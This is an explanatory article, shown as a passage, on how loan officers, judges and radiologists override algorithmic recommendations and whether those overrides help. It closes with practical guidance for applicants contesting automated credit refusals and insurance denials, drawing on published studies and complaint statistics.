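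The benefit came almost entirely from private companies with no Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn account. For listed companies, and for private ones that used social media, the slider made no detectable difference to late payment. Costello and colleagues suggest that software can now learn enough from public sources to match a lender who knows the customer, but it can't do so for the most obscure companies. The lenders' notes include information the software lacked, such as a customer's promise to pay eventually because the supplier had been "cool enough to give us 45 day terms".

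Discretion had the opposite effect on customers that many suppliers were competing for. Lenders with the slider saw more late payment from these customers than the other group. They may have accepted slower payers to win business, since these customers' orders grew 68% more. That figure is surprisingly large, however, and includes customers' own projections. If lenders did make this trade-off, some overrides that look like mistakes in the payment data were good decisions for the company, because the software predicts only late payment and a supplier also cares about sales.

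The results call for caution because the researchers could not see who moved the slider and had to infer its use from the amounts lent. They also chose which kinds of customer to compare without registering a plan in advance. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The experiment compares more discretion with less, so it can't show how full automation would have performed.

### Choosing what to override

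In the supplier experiment, lenders decided for themselves when their judgment was better than the software's. Tian Lu of Arizona State University and Yingjie Zhang of Peking University ran field experiments with a company in China that makes very small loans, to test whether staff are better at choosing which outputs to override when they can see the reasons for them.

*Better together* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2025) reports that 12.8% of a company's loans defaulted before it introduced software to assess applicants. Loan staff saw either 12 standard facts about an applicant, such as income and payment history, or those facts and about 60 more, including alcohol purchases, phone use, and visits to cinemas and hospitals. With the larger set of facts, 10.6% of loans defaulted when staff decided alone, 5.2% when the software decided alone, and 3.1% when staff decided with the software's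 output and an explanation of it.

The paper *1 + 1 > 2?* also found that staff improved on the software only when they had both the extra facts and the explanations. With both, they connected the extra facts with others they had overlooked, and so corrected some of the software's mistakes. They also reduced a gap between men and women. The software had treated online gaming as an important sign of creditworthiness, and men are more likely to play.

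A low default rate is an incomplete measure of success, because a lender can always reduce defaults by refusing more people. *The Power of Disagreement*, another paper from this research, is more useful here because it examines when staff disagreed with the algorithm and whether they were right to. Staff and the algorithm performed better together than either did alone. But differences in how they assessed applicants led to more disagreement without improving their joint decisions. Staff chose their overrides well when the algorithm seemed to contradict itself, as it might if it recommended refusal but gave a long record of punctual payments as a main reason.

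In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an interview about this paper, Lu says that showing staff the algorithm's main signals made their overrides more selective but hardly changed how often they disagreed with it. The algorithm was already very accurate, so the gains came from a small number of cases, and staff who disagreed too often made decisions worse. According to Lu, the better overrides reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing approvals of people who later defaulted.

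Explanations did better here than in most of the laboratory experiments. One possible reason is that these staff assessed loans for a living and could compare each signal with a detailed file. The participants who saw a formula for apartment prices had much less to check it against.

Explanations can also mislead experienced staff. Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) ran a field experiment with counsellors at a public employment service, reported in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*. They argue that when an explanation includes a factor that conflicts with a counsellor's beliefs, it can draw attention away from other factors that matter. For example, a loan officer who reads that a recent house move raised an applicant's risk might focus on disputing this and overlook three missed payments. One unconvincing reason is not enough to override a flag that the rest of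 the evidence supports.

### What loan officers add and what distorts their judgement

A loan officer who interviews applicants can learn things that aren't in their files, but she may also be tired, behind on her targets or inclined to favour someone from her home town. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both effects at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Officers made all the lending decisions until 2020, and software made them from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then officers have had the final say again, after seeing the software's recommendation. The company brought them back partly because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, which limited how much more the software could charge risky borrowers to cover losses on their loans.

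The software uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve a loan, and at what amount, interest rate and term. An officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and must write down the reasons for her decision. Chen and colleagues examined 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The software had recommended refusing 61% of them.

That 61% is not the share of refusals that officers overrode. The company may not keep records of applicants it turned down, so nobody can count the refusals that officers upheld. Chen and colleagues report that officers rarely rejected applicants whom the software had approved.

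Average profit under the officers' decisions was 13,153 yuan per loan, about 9% more than the estimated 12,109 yuan if the company had followed the software. But the officers reduced profit on about 43% of the loans. Their loans were about 27% larger on average than the software recommended, and loan size was the main source of the differences in profit, so the average gain may have come more from lending more money than from choosing borrowers well.

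The estimate for the software assumes that the company would have recovered the same share of its money by following the software, even where the software would have refused the borrower and the company would have lent to someone else. This favours the officers, because it excludes any benefit from the software identifying bad borrowers. The effect on profit may be small, since the company recovers nearly all the money it lends. But its collection methods can include contacting late payers' relatives and business associates to shame them, and the profit figures leave out the harm this does to borrowers.

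Officers added an average of 0.21 in profit per 100 lent, but the differences between loans are more informative. The table shows how much more or less they added when each circumstance applied.

| Circumstance | Difference in the officers' contribution per 100 lent |
|---|---|
| The officer noted likely support from the borrower's family | +0.46 |
| The officer wrote long comments | +0.37 |
| The officer approved the loan at a peak hour | −0.23 |
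| The officer asked for documents the software had already processed | −0.48 |
| The officer was behind colleagues in the number of approvals | −0.70 |
| The officer and borrower came from the same place | −1.00 |
| The borrower also had loans from other lenders | −1.47 |

These are correlations, but the company assigned applications to officers at random, which makes some other explanations less likely. Favouritism apparently outweighed any help that a shared home town may have given officers in judging a borrower's character.

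Chen and colleagues interpret the results for document requests and borrowers with several loans as signs of algorithm aversion, and one officer did tell them that "we have better judgement than the model". But an officer who asks for financial statements may be checking the evidence, as a reviewer in Colorado will have to do, and may ask more often when the business is hard to understand. An organisation should hesitate to use this result as a reason to discourage such requests.

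Other research gives a clearer reason not to let officers reweigh the recorded data. Liu's *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* found that a machine learning model used such data far better than loan officers did. The officers used only a few of the facts that helped predict repayment and concentrated on conspicuous ones, such as large jumps in cash flow. However, they also used these facts as red flags to decide where to ask more questions. An officer who asks about an unexplained jump can learn, for example, that the borrower sold a delivery van, which the model may be unable to find out.

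Staff sometimes seem to improve on a system's predictions using the same information. LendingClub, an American online lender, selects some borrowers at random for verification, after which an employee can review the software's decision. *Second Opinions* (2026) compares these borrowers with others who had identical credit profiles. Reviewed borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates, and the increases helped predict who would default, even after accounting for the software's predictions. The study attributes this to better screening, though it also suggests reviewers may have raised rates as a precaution. Borrowers therefore can't assume that a human review will be lenient.

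### Cases that do not fit the form

Statistical studies of overrides provide little information about applicants whose circumstances the software cannot record. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, examined how German banks handle such applicants for consumer loans of up to about one million euros. The researchers held a discussion with 13 experts and interviewed 19, ten of whom worked for lenders.

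The banks' software shows a green light for applicants whom front-office staff should generally approve and a red light for those they should reject. A yellow light means the software has no clear recommendation. The loan officer then contacts a risk analyst, who considers further criteria and can decide largely independently. Staff can override a green or red light in special circumstances, or bypass the software and process the application by hand.

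One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension started. The payment was enough to live on until then, but the software recorded him as having no income. Another expert was surprised to see parents on parental leave get a home loan, after an employee found their situation understandable and suggested doing everything manually. In both cases staff knew exactly what the software had got wrong, so these overrides resemble Meehl's broken-leg example.

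The freedom to override a rating can also hurt an applicant. An adviser complained that colleagues in the credit department sometimes turned down a sound business because the bank had once had a default in the same industry. A single default is weak evidence about a whole industry, and the rating may already include industry risk.

Züger and colleagues' interviews show that these overrides happen, but not how common they are or whether the loans performed well. People also tend to remember their good decisions when a researcher asks about their work. The study's most useful finding may be an internal expert's remark that online applications have no free text field, so applicants can't describe anything the bank hasn't anticipated. If parental leave keeps causing manual decisions, the bank should add a field for it instead of relying on every officer to notice.

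### Judges and radiologists

Bail judges, who decide whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail before trial, also had more information than the software, but most of them did not use it well. They could consider details of the current charges and problems such as mental illness, which the algorithm did not use. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that these judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk ones.

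When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done. Most made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

An override rate of 54% would not be a problem in itself. In the earlier example of a system with COMPAS's AUC, nearly half the flags were wrong, so a judge would be right to override nearly half of them. The difficulty is identifying which ones. If 46 of 100 detention recommendations are wrong and a judge overrides 54 at random, she releases about 25 people who would have stayed out of trouble and 29 who would not.

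A judge may also release more people because she thinks jail before trial is a serious harm, a possibility the researchers examined. In that case she disagrees with the threshold rather than the prediction. A court that wants to detain fewer people would do better to raise the threshold and release the defendants with the lowest predicted risk. If a judge instead overrides recommendations and chooses no better than at random, she will release some of the riskiest defendants and keep some of the safest in jail.

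Angelova and colleagues developed statistical methods to deal with selective labels, so their figures are estimates rather than counts. A court could not reproduce them by comparing each judge's overrides with a list of later arrests.

Radiologists in an experiment also had trouble combining their own judgment with a prediction. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions, contextual information about the patient, or both. The contextual information improved their performance on average, but the AI's predictions did not. The study used 227 radiologists and 324 chest X-ray cases, according to a summary of the work.

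Agarwal and colleagues looked for two mistakes that might explain this. A radiologist may give the AI's prediction too little weight compared with her own reading, or she may treat the two as independent evidence although both come from the same X-ray. A loan officer makes the second mistake if she takes a flag to confirm her own doubts when both are based on the same debt.

The experiment used past cases, so the radiologists' decisions did not affect anyone's treatment. It still suggests that a hospital or bank might gain more by giving staff information about the patient or customer than by giving them another prediction from data they already have.

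### Extra information and feedback

Judges and suppliers both had extra information, so that alone does not explain why some staff did better than the software. The suppliers were deciding about customers they dealt with repeatedly, whereas a judge may never have met the defendant. Suppliers also report payments every month, so they can soon see whether a customer has fallen behind. A judge has to wait for a released defendant to miss a hearing or commit a crime, and gets no feedback on defendants she detains.

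These settings differ in many ways besides the speed of feedback, so they don't establish that quick feedback makes people good at overriding. The Chinese business lender provides a more direct comparison, because it changed how it assessed officers partway through the study. Before July 2024, it had no formal evaluation policy, and officers had reason to care mainly about how many loans they approved. After that, it gave equal weight to the number of approvals and the default rate over the previous 12 months.

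After staff were made responsible for results, information about family support and business prospects added more to profit than before, and the losses linked to shared home towns and remote branches shrank. But officers who fell behind their colleagues did more damage, as did those who showed algorithm aversion. Signs of fatigue also appeared, which had been absent in the first half of the year. Perhaps officers who feared blame for a default trusted their own judgement more and worked harder at each file. Being responsible for results gave staff a reason to use what they knew, but it did not teach them when the software was more likely to be right.

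Bonuses can also affect which information staff look for. Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* describes an experiment in which participants acted as loan officers and decided on real loans of $10,000. They overrode the AI's profitable recommendations more often when an explanation showed that it penalised women or borrowers who were not white. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they looked for the AI's predictions and avoided its explanations. A lender that wants staff to notice discrimination should therefore not make explanations optional, particularly if it pays staff for low default rates.

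### Freedom to depart on paper and in practice

Staff may be legally free to override an output and still find it risky. The previous section suggested that fear of blame encourages people to accept flags, but its experiments did not test this. Elections provide a test. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and that their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards.

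Defendants' rate of misconduct before trial hardly changed, so the judges' extra caution sent more people to jail with little measurable benefit to public safety. Voters can blame a judge for a crime by someone she released against the algorithm's advice, but they will seldom hear about a harmless person she kept in jail.

A recommendation can also protect a judge who wants to be lenient. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared similar cases in which bail judges did and did not receive an algorithmic recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. Discussing this research in *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) points out that judges changed their decisions even when the predicted risk had not changed and they had learnt nothing new about the defendant. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes some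 decisions safer for the judge, who can presumably point to it if something goes wrong.

The wording on the screen therefore matters as well as the score. A lender that replaces "23% risk of default" with "recommend refusal" gives the officer no more information, but may make her less willing to approve the loan. If the lender wants her to use her own judgement on borderline files, it could show her the score alone or a neutral message like the yellow light in German banks.

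Letting staff override a system can also make treatment less equal. Judges differed in how closely they followed the lenient recommendations, and Albright found that the recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. A court that checked only the scores for bias would have missed this, because the difference arose from how judges used the scores.

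### Whether to restrict overrides

The strongest reason to restrict overrides is that most people seem to be bad at them. If nine judges in ten do worse than the algorithm, a rule against overriding would improve most of their decisions, at least by the study's measures. It would also prevent defendants with the same score from being treated differently because they had different judges. Evidence from lending also supports restrictions when staff have other motives. Chen and colleagues cite research by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams in which software outperformed human underwriters on car loans, partly because the underwriters set prices too low to win business.

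Those who defend discretion can reply that banning overrides would also stop the one judge in ten who does better, the supplier who knows an obscure customer, and the adviser who knows about a severance payment. The software will not correct such errors because the relevant fact is not in its data. A lender that always follows its flags also never learns whether flagged applicants would have repaid. Overrides let it find out for some of them, although officers do not choose those applicants at random.

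Letting staff override a system may have benefits that accuracy figures miss. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on investment advice with a large European savings bank. Giving a banker the final say over the AI's advice did not reduce its quality, and customers were more likely to follow it than advice from the AI alone, especially on riskier decisions. As a result, they ended up better off. This benefit depends on the advice being good, because a banker's approval could also make customers more willing to follow bad advice.

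In the European Union, a complete ban on overrides would also make a lender's decisions fully automated, giving applicants the rights that the GDPR attaches to such decisions. The lender would still need someone with the authority to reverse a decision when an applicant exercises those rights.

The evidence supports limiting overrides more than banning them. Loan officers could have more freedom to override when the software has little data about an applicant, and less when the applicant's record is long and complete. Where salespeople compete for customers, someone else could approve overrides. Officers could also be required to name the fact that the software lacks or the reason that does not fit the file. That rule would have allowed the loan to the man with the severance payment, but it would not have let an officer refuse a sound business because "we've had a default in that industry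 before." Lu similarly recommends rules on when staff can override and regular checks on how overrides affect both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals.

Another option is to give discretion only to people who have used it well. The bail results make this attractive, but a lender needs a long record to identify them. In the earlier loan example, 14% of flagged applicants default, and lending to them is profitable only if fewer than 9.1% do. Suppose 20 officers with no special skill each approve 50 flagged applicants at random. About three of the officers will have four or fewer defaults and appear to be making money. With 200 approvals each, probably none would, but an officer could take years to make that many, and the lender would pay for the defaults in the meantime.

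## What an applicant can do with an automated refusal

A refused applicant can influence what the reviewing employee reads. He has the best chance of changing the decision if he can show that a specific entry in his file is false or that the file leaves out something important. Otherwise, he will often do better to apply elsewhere, borrow less or wait.

### Finding the mistake

An applicant should start with the lender's reasons, and ask for more specific ones if those are vague. He should then get the data behind them, usually his credit report, and check the entries that could explain each reason against his own records. He should also read the rest of the report, because a lender gives only its main reasons, and a false entry that didn't affect this decision may affect the next lender's.

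What he does next depends on what he finds:

| What he finds | Example | First step |
|---|---|---|
| False data | The report lists a debt he has repaid | Send proof to the bureau and the lender, and ask for a new assessment |
| True data that leaves out something important | He missed payments while in hospital and is now back at work | Ask for a human review and send documents |
| A fixed rule | The bank refuses everyone without a credit record | Ask whether the bank makes exceptions, or find a lender without the rule |
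| A pessimistic forecast from true and complete data | His income is low for the loan he wants | Apply elsewhere, ask for a smaller loan or accept the refusal |

Correcting false data should normally come first. A reviewer who sees a repaid debt still listed as owed is likely to uphold the refusal, and another lender that buys the same report is likely to refuse too. Someone who is about to lose a house can't wait a month for the bureau to correct the report, so he should send proof of repayment to each lender with his application. A formal appeal, where one exists, makes most sense after a reviewer has ignored the applicant's documents.

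When a credit file is short, it is easy to confuse misleading data with false data. Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021) explains that a single late payment many years ago can do outsized damage to someone with little other credit history. The entry is true, so the bureau will not remove it. The applicant would do better to send the lender other evidence of paying on time, such as two years of rent receipts.

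### Whether people recognise a wrong refusal

People are good at spotting false data in a refusal but much worse at noticing poor reasoning by the lender. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note from the Financial Conduct Authority, the British financial regulator, reports an experiment on this with 8,860 UK adults. Each participant judged five credit card applications after seeing the applicant's profile, the outcome, and a message from the lender about how an algorithm had helped with the decision. They had to imagine being the applicant, treat the profile as true, and either accept or challenge the decision. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make mistakes and paid them for each correct answer.

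One acceptance and one refusal were correct. The other three decisions were wrongful refusals, each with a different kind of error. In the first, the algorithm counted a debt collection account that did not exist, according to the profile. In the second, it based the refusal only on debt collection accounts and left out the applicant's income of £180,000 and his use of only 11% of his available credit. In the third, it left out relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

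Participants received one of four explanations, assigned at random. The baseline explanation listed all the data available to the algorithm, whether or not it had used them, with the source of each item and the average for past applicants. The second listed only the factors the algorithm had used, how important each was, and whether it had helped or hurt the application. The third combined the two but left out any data the algorithm had not used. The fourth added the exact decision rule to the third. *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) gives this rule for the correct acceptance. The rule in effect accepted anyone with no debt collection accounts and no late payments in the past 24 months.

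The table shows the share of correct judgements with the baseline explanation, and the difference from that share, in percentage points, with each other explanation. The last row shows how many people felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision.

| | Baseline | Factors used | Combined | Combined, with exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
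| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal based on a single factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Confident of challenging a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

Only 31% of people given the fullest explanation challenged the refusal that ignored the £280,000 income. Yet more of them felt able to challenge a mistake, and 78% considered the information sufficient, compared with 62% in the baseline group. A lender that tested its refusal letters by asking customers whether they were clear would probably choose the least effective version.

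The rule itself accounts for part of the harm. Adding it to the same explanation lowered correct challenges by 12 points for the single-factor refusal, 5 points for the ignored facts and 2 points for the wrong data. It did not change how people judged the two correct decisions.

The extra detail helped people identify the most important factor. With the baseline explanation, 67% could do so, and the other explanations raised this by 16 to 18 percentage points. Every message described the algorithm's role in its opening lines, but only 46% of the baseline group knew that it flagged risky applications for staff to examine. Adding the combined details and the rule reduced this to about a third.

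Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses. One is that a simple error stands out more when there is less to read. In the correct acceptance, for example, the baseline message listed six facts about the applicant, while the other messages listed only the two the algorithm had used. This could explain why people who saw shorter lists were slightly better at finding the wrong data. It also fits the earlier apartment experiments, in which people who saw a model's formula became worse at correcting its mistakes.

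The other hypothesis is that people who see the algorithm's logic check whether it was followed but forget to ask whether it makes sense. Someone who reads that the bank refuses anyone with a debt collection account, and sees that the applicant has one, may consider the matter settled. The researchers acknowledge that both hypotheses are speculative, because they did not design the experiment to test them.

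The layout may also explain the third wrongful refusal. The baseline message made the applicant's £280,000 income hard to miss by showing it next to the average for past applicants, about £43,000. The other messages left out data the algorithm had not used, so participants had to notice the income in the profile. The second hypothesis better fits the effect of adding the rule, which the layout can't explain because both groups in that comparison saw the same data.

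The experiment has serious limits. The researchers built a simple algorithm from real credit files and counted a refusal as wrong if it conflicted with their own prediction of whether the applicant would miss a payment within a year. They had no actual repayments or defaults to check those predictions against. A person with an income of £180,000 and a recent debt collection account might well miss a payment, so participants who accepted that refusal were not obviously foolish.

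Three of the four refusals were wrong, which is probably a far higher share than a bank's customers should expect to overturn. Someone who challenged every refusal without reading anything would have got four of the five decisions right, or 80%, almost as good as the baseline group and better than the group that saw the rule. Participants could challenge a decision by choosing an answer on a screen, whereas a real applicant has to find documents and write a letter. Every group got an explanation, so the results compare explanations with each other and can't show whether having one helps. Belton and colleagues warn that results could differ for other products or more complicated algorithms.

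Before reading the lender's explanation, an applicant can write down the facts about his finances that he thinks a sensible lender would consider, then compare his list with the lender's reasons. If the lender has ignored his permanent job and £30,000 in savings, he can raise that in a review, even if the software followed its rule perfectly. Nobody in the experiment tried this, but it addresses the error that participants most often overlooked.

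### Whether a fair-sounding process makes people accept mistakes

An explanation may also affect whether people feel that a lender has treated them fairly, and so whether they complain. Belton and colleagues mention two earlier studies. Binns and colleagues found that the style of explanation mattered less to people's sense of justice than the situation in which an organisation used the algorithm. Dodge and colleagues, in a small experiment with 160 participants, found that the type of explanation influenced how fair people thought a system was. These results are compatible, since the wording could matter somewhat within one situation but less than whether the decision is about, say, a loan or a job.

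It is less clear how a human reviewer affects people's willingness to contest. Every message in the British experiment told applicants that staff made the decision with the algorithm's help, so the experiment didn't test decisions made by software alone. In the savings bank experiment described earlier, customers followed the AI's investment advice more often when a banker had the final say. If people react to refusals the same way, mentioning a human reviewer could make them accept more decisions, including wrong ones.

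A lender should be careful about treating a fall in complaints as evidence that its decisions have improved, because applicants may just find the process more convincing. For the same reason, a polite and detailed refusal letter should not by itself persuade an applicant that the decision is right.

### When contesting is worth the effort

An applicant who suspects a mistake still has to decide whether it is worth his time to contest it. The expected gain from contesting is:

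chance the refusal is wrong × chance of reversal if it is wrong × benefit of reversal

An applicant should contest a refusal if the expected gain is greater than the cost of the effort. Suppose a man is 90% sure that he was refused a loan because of an old entry for a debt he has since repaid. He has a letter confirming repayment, and thinks the lender will reverse 60% of such refusals. The loan would save him 500 compared with the best offer elsewhere, so his expected gain from contesting is 0.9 × 0.6 × 500 = 270. If contesting takes four hours and he values his time at 20 an hour, it costs him 80, so he should contest.

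If the applicant has lost the letter and the chance of reversal drops to 10%, the expected gain is 45, and he should first try to get another copy. The quality of his evidence can matter more than how sure he is that he is right.

The value of a review also depends on what the applicant means by "wrong". In the earlier loan example, 86% of flagged applicants would have repaid. The lender already knows that most would, and refuses them because the defaults cost too much. An applicant who argues only that he would very probably have repaid is therefore giving the lender no new information, and his chance of reversal might be 2%. The expected gain from a review is then 0.86 × 0.02 × 500, or less than 9, so he may have little reason to ask for one even if he would have repaid.

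An applicant should measure the benefit of disputing a refusal against his next best option. If another lender will give him the same loan for 50 more, winning the dispute saves him only 50 on that loan, however unjust the refusal was. Removing a false entry from his credit report also helps with later applications. If the entry would add 200 in interest to a car loan next year, he should count that 200 too.

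The sums are larger for a benefit claimant. Suppose a claimant would lose 6,000 over the coming year, and thinks there is only a 30% chance that the agency is wrong and a 50% chance that a hearing would correct the error. The expected gain from contesting is 900, enough to justify several days of work. The formula probably understates the case for contesting, because a claimant who loses rent money can also lose their home.

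### What happens to credit report disputes

The applicant has to guess how likely a refusal is to be reversed, and published figures are of limited help. The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, more than twice as many as the year before, and 88% concerned credit or consumer reporting, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) reports that the most common subject of credit reporting complaints was inaccurate information, followed by improper use of reports and how companies investigated disputes.

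Like the complaints to SCHUFA, these numbers don't show what share of credit reports contain errors. The CFPB also says that people who abuse the complaints system cause some of the strain on it. Credit reporting complaints rose from about 150,000 in 2019 to more than five million in 2025, but the bureaus' data is unlikely to have become more than thirty times worse.

The share of complaints that lead to relief, such as a corrected entry, has also changed too fast to be a good measure of errors. The three main American bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, reported relief for 25% of complaints in 2019 and less than 2% in 2021, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2022). According to a ProPublica investigation quoted by the consumer group Public Citizen, Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in consumers' favour in 2024 before its rate fell steeply, and TransUnion's rate had roughly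 halved by October 2025. Much of the variation probably reflects how the bureaus chose to handle complaints, though the mix of complaints may also have changed.

Accounts differ on how well the credit bureaus have handled complaints recently. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, counts more than 2.7 million credit reporting complaints that have gone without relief since January 2025. The CFPB says the bureaus closed more than 1.3 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2024 and reported making more corrections and deletions in 2025 than in earlier years. These accounts can both be true, because if the number of complaints more than doubles, a bureau can correct more entries than before while helping a smaller share of the people who complain.

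Most of these figures cover only complaints sent through the CFPB. According to ProPublica, the outcomes of disputes in the bureaus' own systems are not public, so an applicant who uses those systems can't look up how often disputes succeed. He should also contact each bureau separately. ProPublica describes a person in Texas who complained about a fraudulent account and got relief from Equifax but not from TransUnion or Experian. A lender that bought its report from either of them could still have seen the account.

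Disputing an entry can take a lot of effort. Cristina Pullen, a law student writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, explains that bureaus don't have to take a consumer's word. She says that bureaus and the companies that supply their data commonly dismiss disputes as "frivolous" unless the consumer has prepared them meticulously. That is hard on people who pay in cash or have lost their records. She describes a nurse whose file contained someone else's information. The nurse received seven identical letters asking for more proof, then sued and won $18.4 million in punitive damages.

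Few people will win anything like that, but the applicant can at least avoid some of the repetition. His letter should identify the entry, state exactly what is wrong with it and include a copy of the proof. He should also send the same letter to the company that reported the debt. That company has a legal duty to pass on corrections, and if it doesn't correct its own records, it may report the false debt again.

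### What happens to insurance appeals

Better figures exist for American health insurance, where the government requires many insurers to publish how often they refuse to pay and how often appeals succeed. The figures cover refusals by both software and staff, so they don't measure how well automated systems work, but they do show that few people contest a refusal.

*Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, covers individual insurance plans sold through the federal website HealthCare.gov. Insurers refused about 85 million claims for treatment by doctors and hospitals in their networks. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these refusals, or about 0.3%, and roughly a third of the appeals succeeded. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of the refusals on appeal, though its counts work out at 63%.

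Appeals succeed more often when the insurer has refused prior authorisation, the approval that some treatments need in advance. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives the results for the largest insurers in 2025:

| Kind of insurance | Standard requests refused | Appealed refusals that the insurer reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage (private plans, mostly for people over 65) | 12% | 67% |
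| Medicaid managed care (plans for people on low incomes) | 14% | 47% |
| HealthCare.gov plans | 18% | 43% |

For 2024, KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* gives an even higher reversal rate of 80.7%, with 11.5% of refusals appealed. The 2024 and 2025 figures cover different insurers and kinds of request, so the gap between them doesn't mean that appeals became less successful. According to Fierce Healthcare's *KFF*, the 80.7% includes partial reversals, in which the patient may have got only some of the treatment.

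Many people who could appeal don't know it. In a 2023 survey by KFF, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to take a refusal to a government agency or independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure. Among people who had a problem with their insurance in the past year, one in ten had filed a formal appeal.

### Why successful appeals overstate the error rate

People who appeal a Medicare Advantage refusal usually have stronger cases than people who don't, because they have a document that contradicts the refusal or a doctor willing to argue with the insurer. These figures therefore don't show that two-thirds of all refusals are wrong.

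Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, and 200 of the refusals are mistaken. Sixty of those 200 people ask for a review, but only 40 of the other 800 do, because they have less to complain about. If the reviewer reverses every mistaken refusal and upholds the rest, 60 of the 100 reviews succeed, a reversal rate of 60%, even though only 20% of all the refusals were mistaken.

In Medicare Advantage in 2024, patients appealed 115 of every 1,000 refusals. Insurers reversed about 93 of these and upheld 22. Nobody reviewed the other 885, so the share of all refusals that were reversible could be anywhere from 9.3%, if none of those would have been reversed on appeal, to 97.8%, if all of them would have been. The true share is probably well below the 80.7% among appealed refusals, but the appeals data can't show how far below. This is similar to the selective labels problem, except that here the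 missing results belong to people who never appealed.

The reversal rate could also understate the share of refusals that are mistaken if people with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can, while others appeal everything on principle. A lender whose reviewers usually defer to the software will report few reversals however many mistakes the software makes.

A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document the insurer needed. In that case the insurer decided reasonably on the information it had, and the appeal supplied the rest. The same can happen with loan refusals, for example if an applicant forgot to attach a payslip.

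Reversal rates also depend on how insurers handle appeals. In Medicare Advantage, Centene reversed more than 90% of appealed refusals and Kaiser Permanente reversed 40%. Centene may make more mistakes, review appeals more generously or receive stronger ones. Medicare Advantage plans reverse more refusals than other plans. If they uphold a refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and the government's health inspectorate has suggested this is one reason for the difference, because it gives plans an incentive to look at the case carefully first.

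For someone deciding whether to appeal, the reversal rate is more useful than the error rate. It combines the chance that a refusal is wrong with the chance that the insurer will correct it, at least for a typical person who appeals. A Medicare Advantage patient with a supportive doctor can start from the 67% reversal rate and check whether her insurer publishes a different figure. At 67%, if she values the time and trouble of an appeal at $100, appealing is worthwhile for any treatment worth more than about $150 to her. If she has no documents and nothing to add, she should assume a lower chance.

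### Whether another lender will make the same mistake

Applying elsewhere works best if the second lender has different information or uses it differently. Two scoring models built from similar data may both be inaccurate for an applicant with irregular income, so a second refusal can be weak evidence that the first was right.

Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat (2025), in *Equilibrium Spillover of Big Data*, study this problem in a theoretical model of a credit market. Borrowers are either good, meaning that they will repay, or bad. They also differ in how hard they are to assess, which the economists call opacity and measure from 0 to 1. Lenders differ in the precision of their screening, also from 0 to 1. A lender with precision α recognises a good borrower only if the borrower's opacity is below:

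β + α(1 − β)

β, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. If β is 0.5, a lender with a precision of 0.4 recognises good borrowers whose opacity is below 0.7, and one with a precision of 0.6 recognises those whose opacity is below 0.8.

The less precise lender refuses every good borrower whom the more precise lender wrongly refuses. If good borrowers are spread evenly over the opacity scale, the less precise lender refuses 30% of them and the more precise one refuses 20%. A good borrower whom the less precise lender has refused therefore has a two in three chance of another refusal from the more precise one. If the lenders made their mistakes independently, that chance would be only 20%.

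In the model, borrowers apply first to the lenders with the lowest interest rates and try more expensive ones if refused. This produces three groups of lenders. The cheapest do only basic screening and serve borrowers who are easy to assess. Others pay for more precise screening and charge higher rates to cover the cost. The most expensive don't screen at all and charge everyone enough to cover many defaults. A reliable borrower with an unusual file can therefore pay the same rate as people who will default.

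The economists released a new version as a working paper in October 2026. According to Market Business News, it compares lenders whose mistakes overlap with equally accurate lenders whose mistakes are independent. When mistakes overlap, the average borrower can pay more even if lenders at each skill level charge lower rates, because more lending shifts to the more expensive groups of lenders. Accuracy figures for each lender would not reveal the overlap, because two lenders could truthfully publish the same false alarm rate whether they refuse the same good borrowers or different ones.

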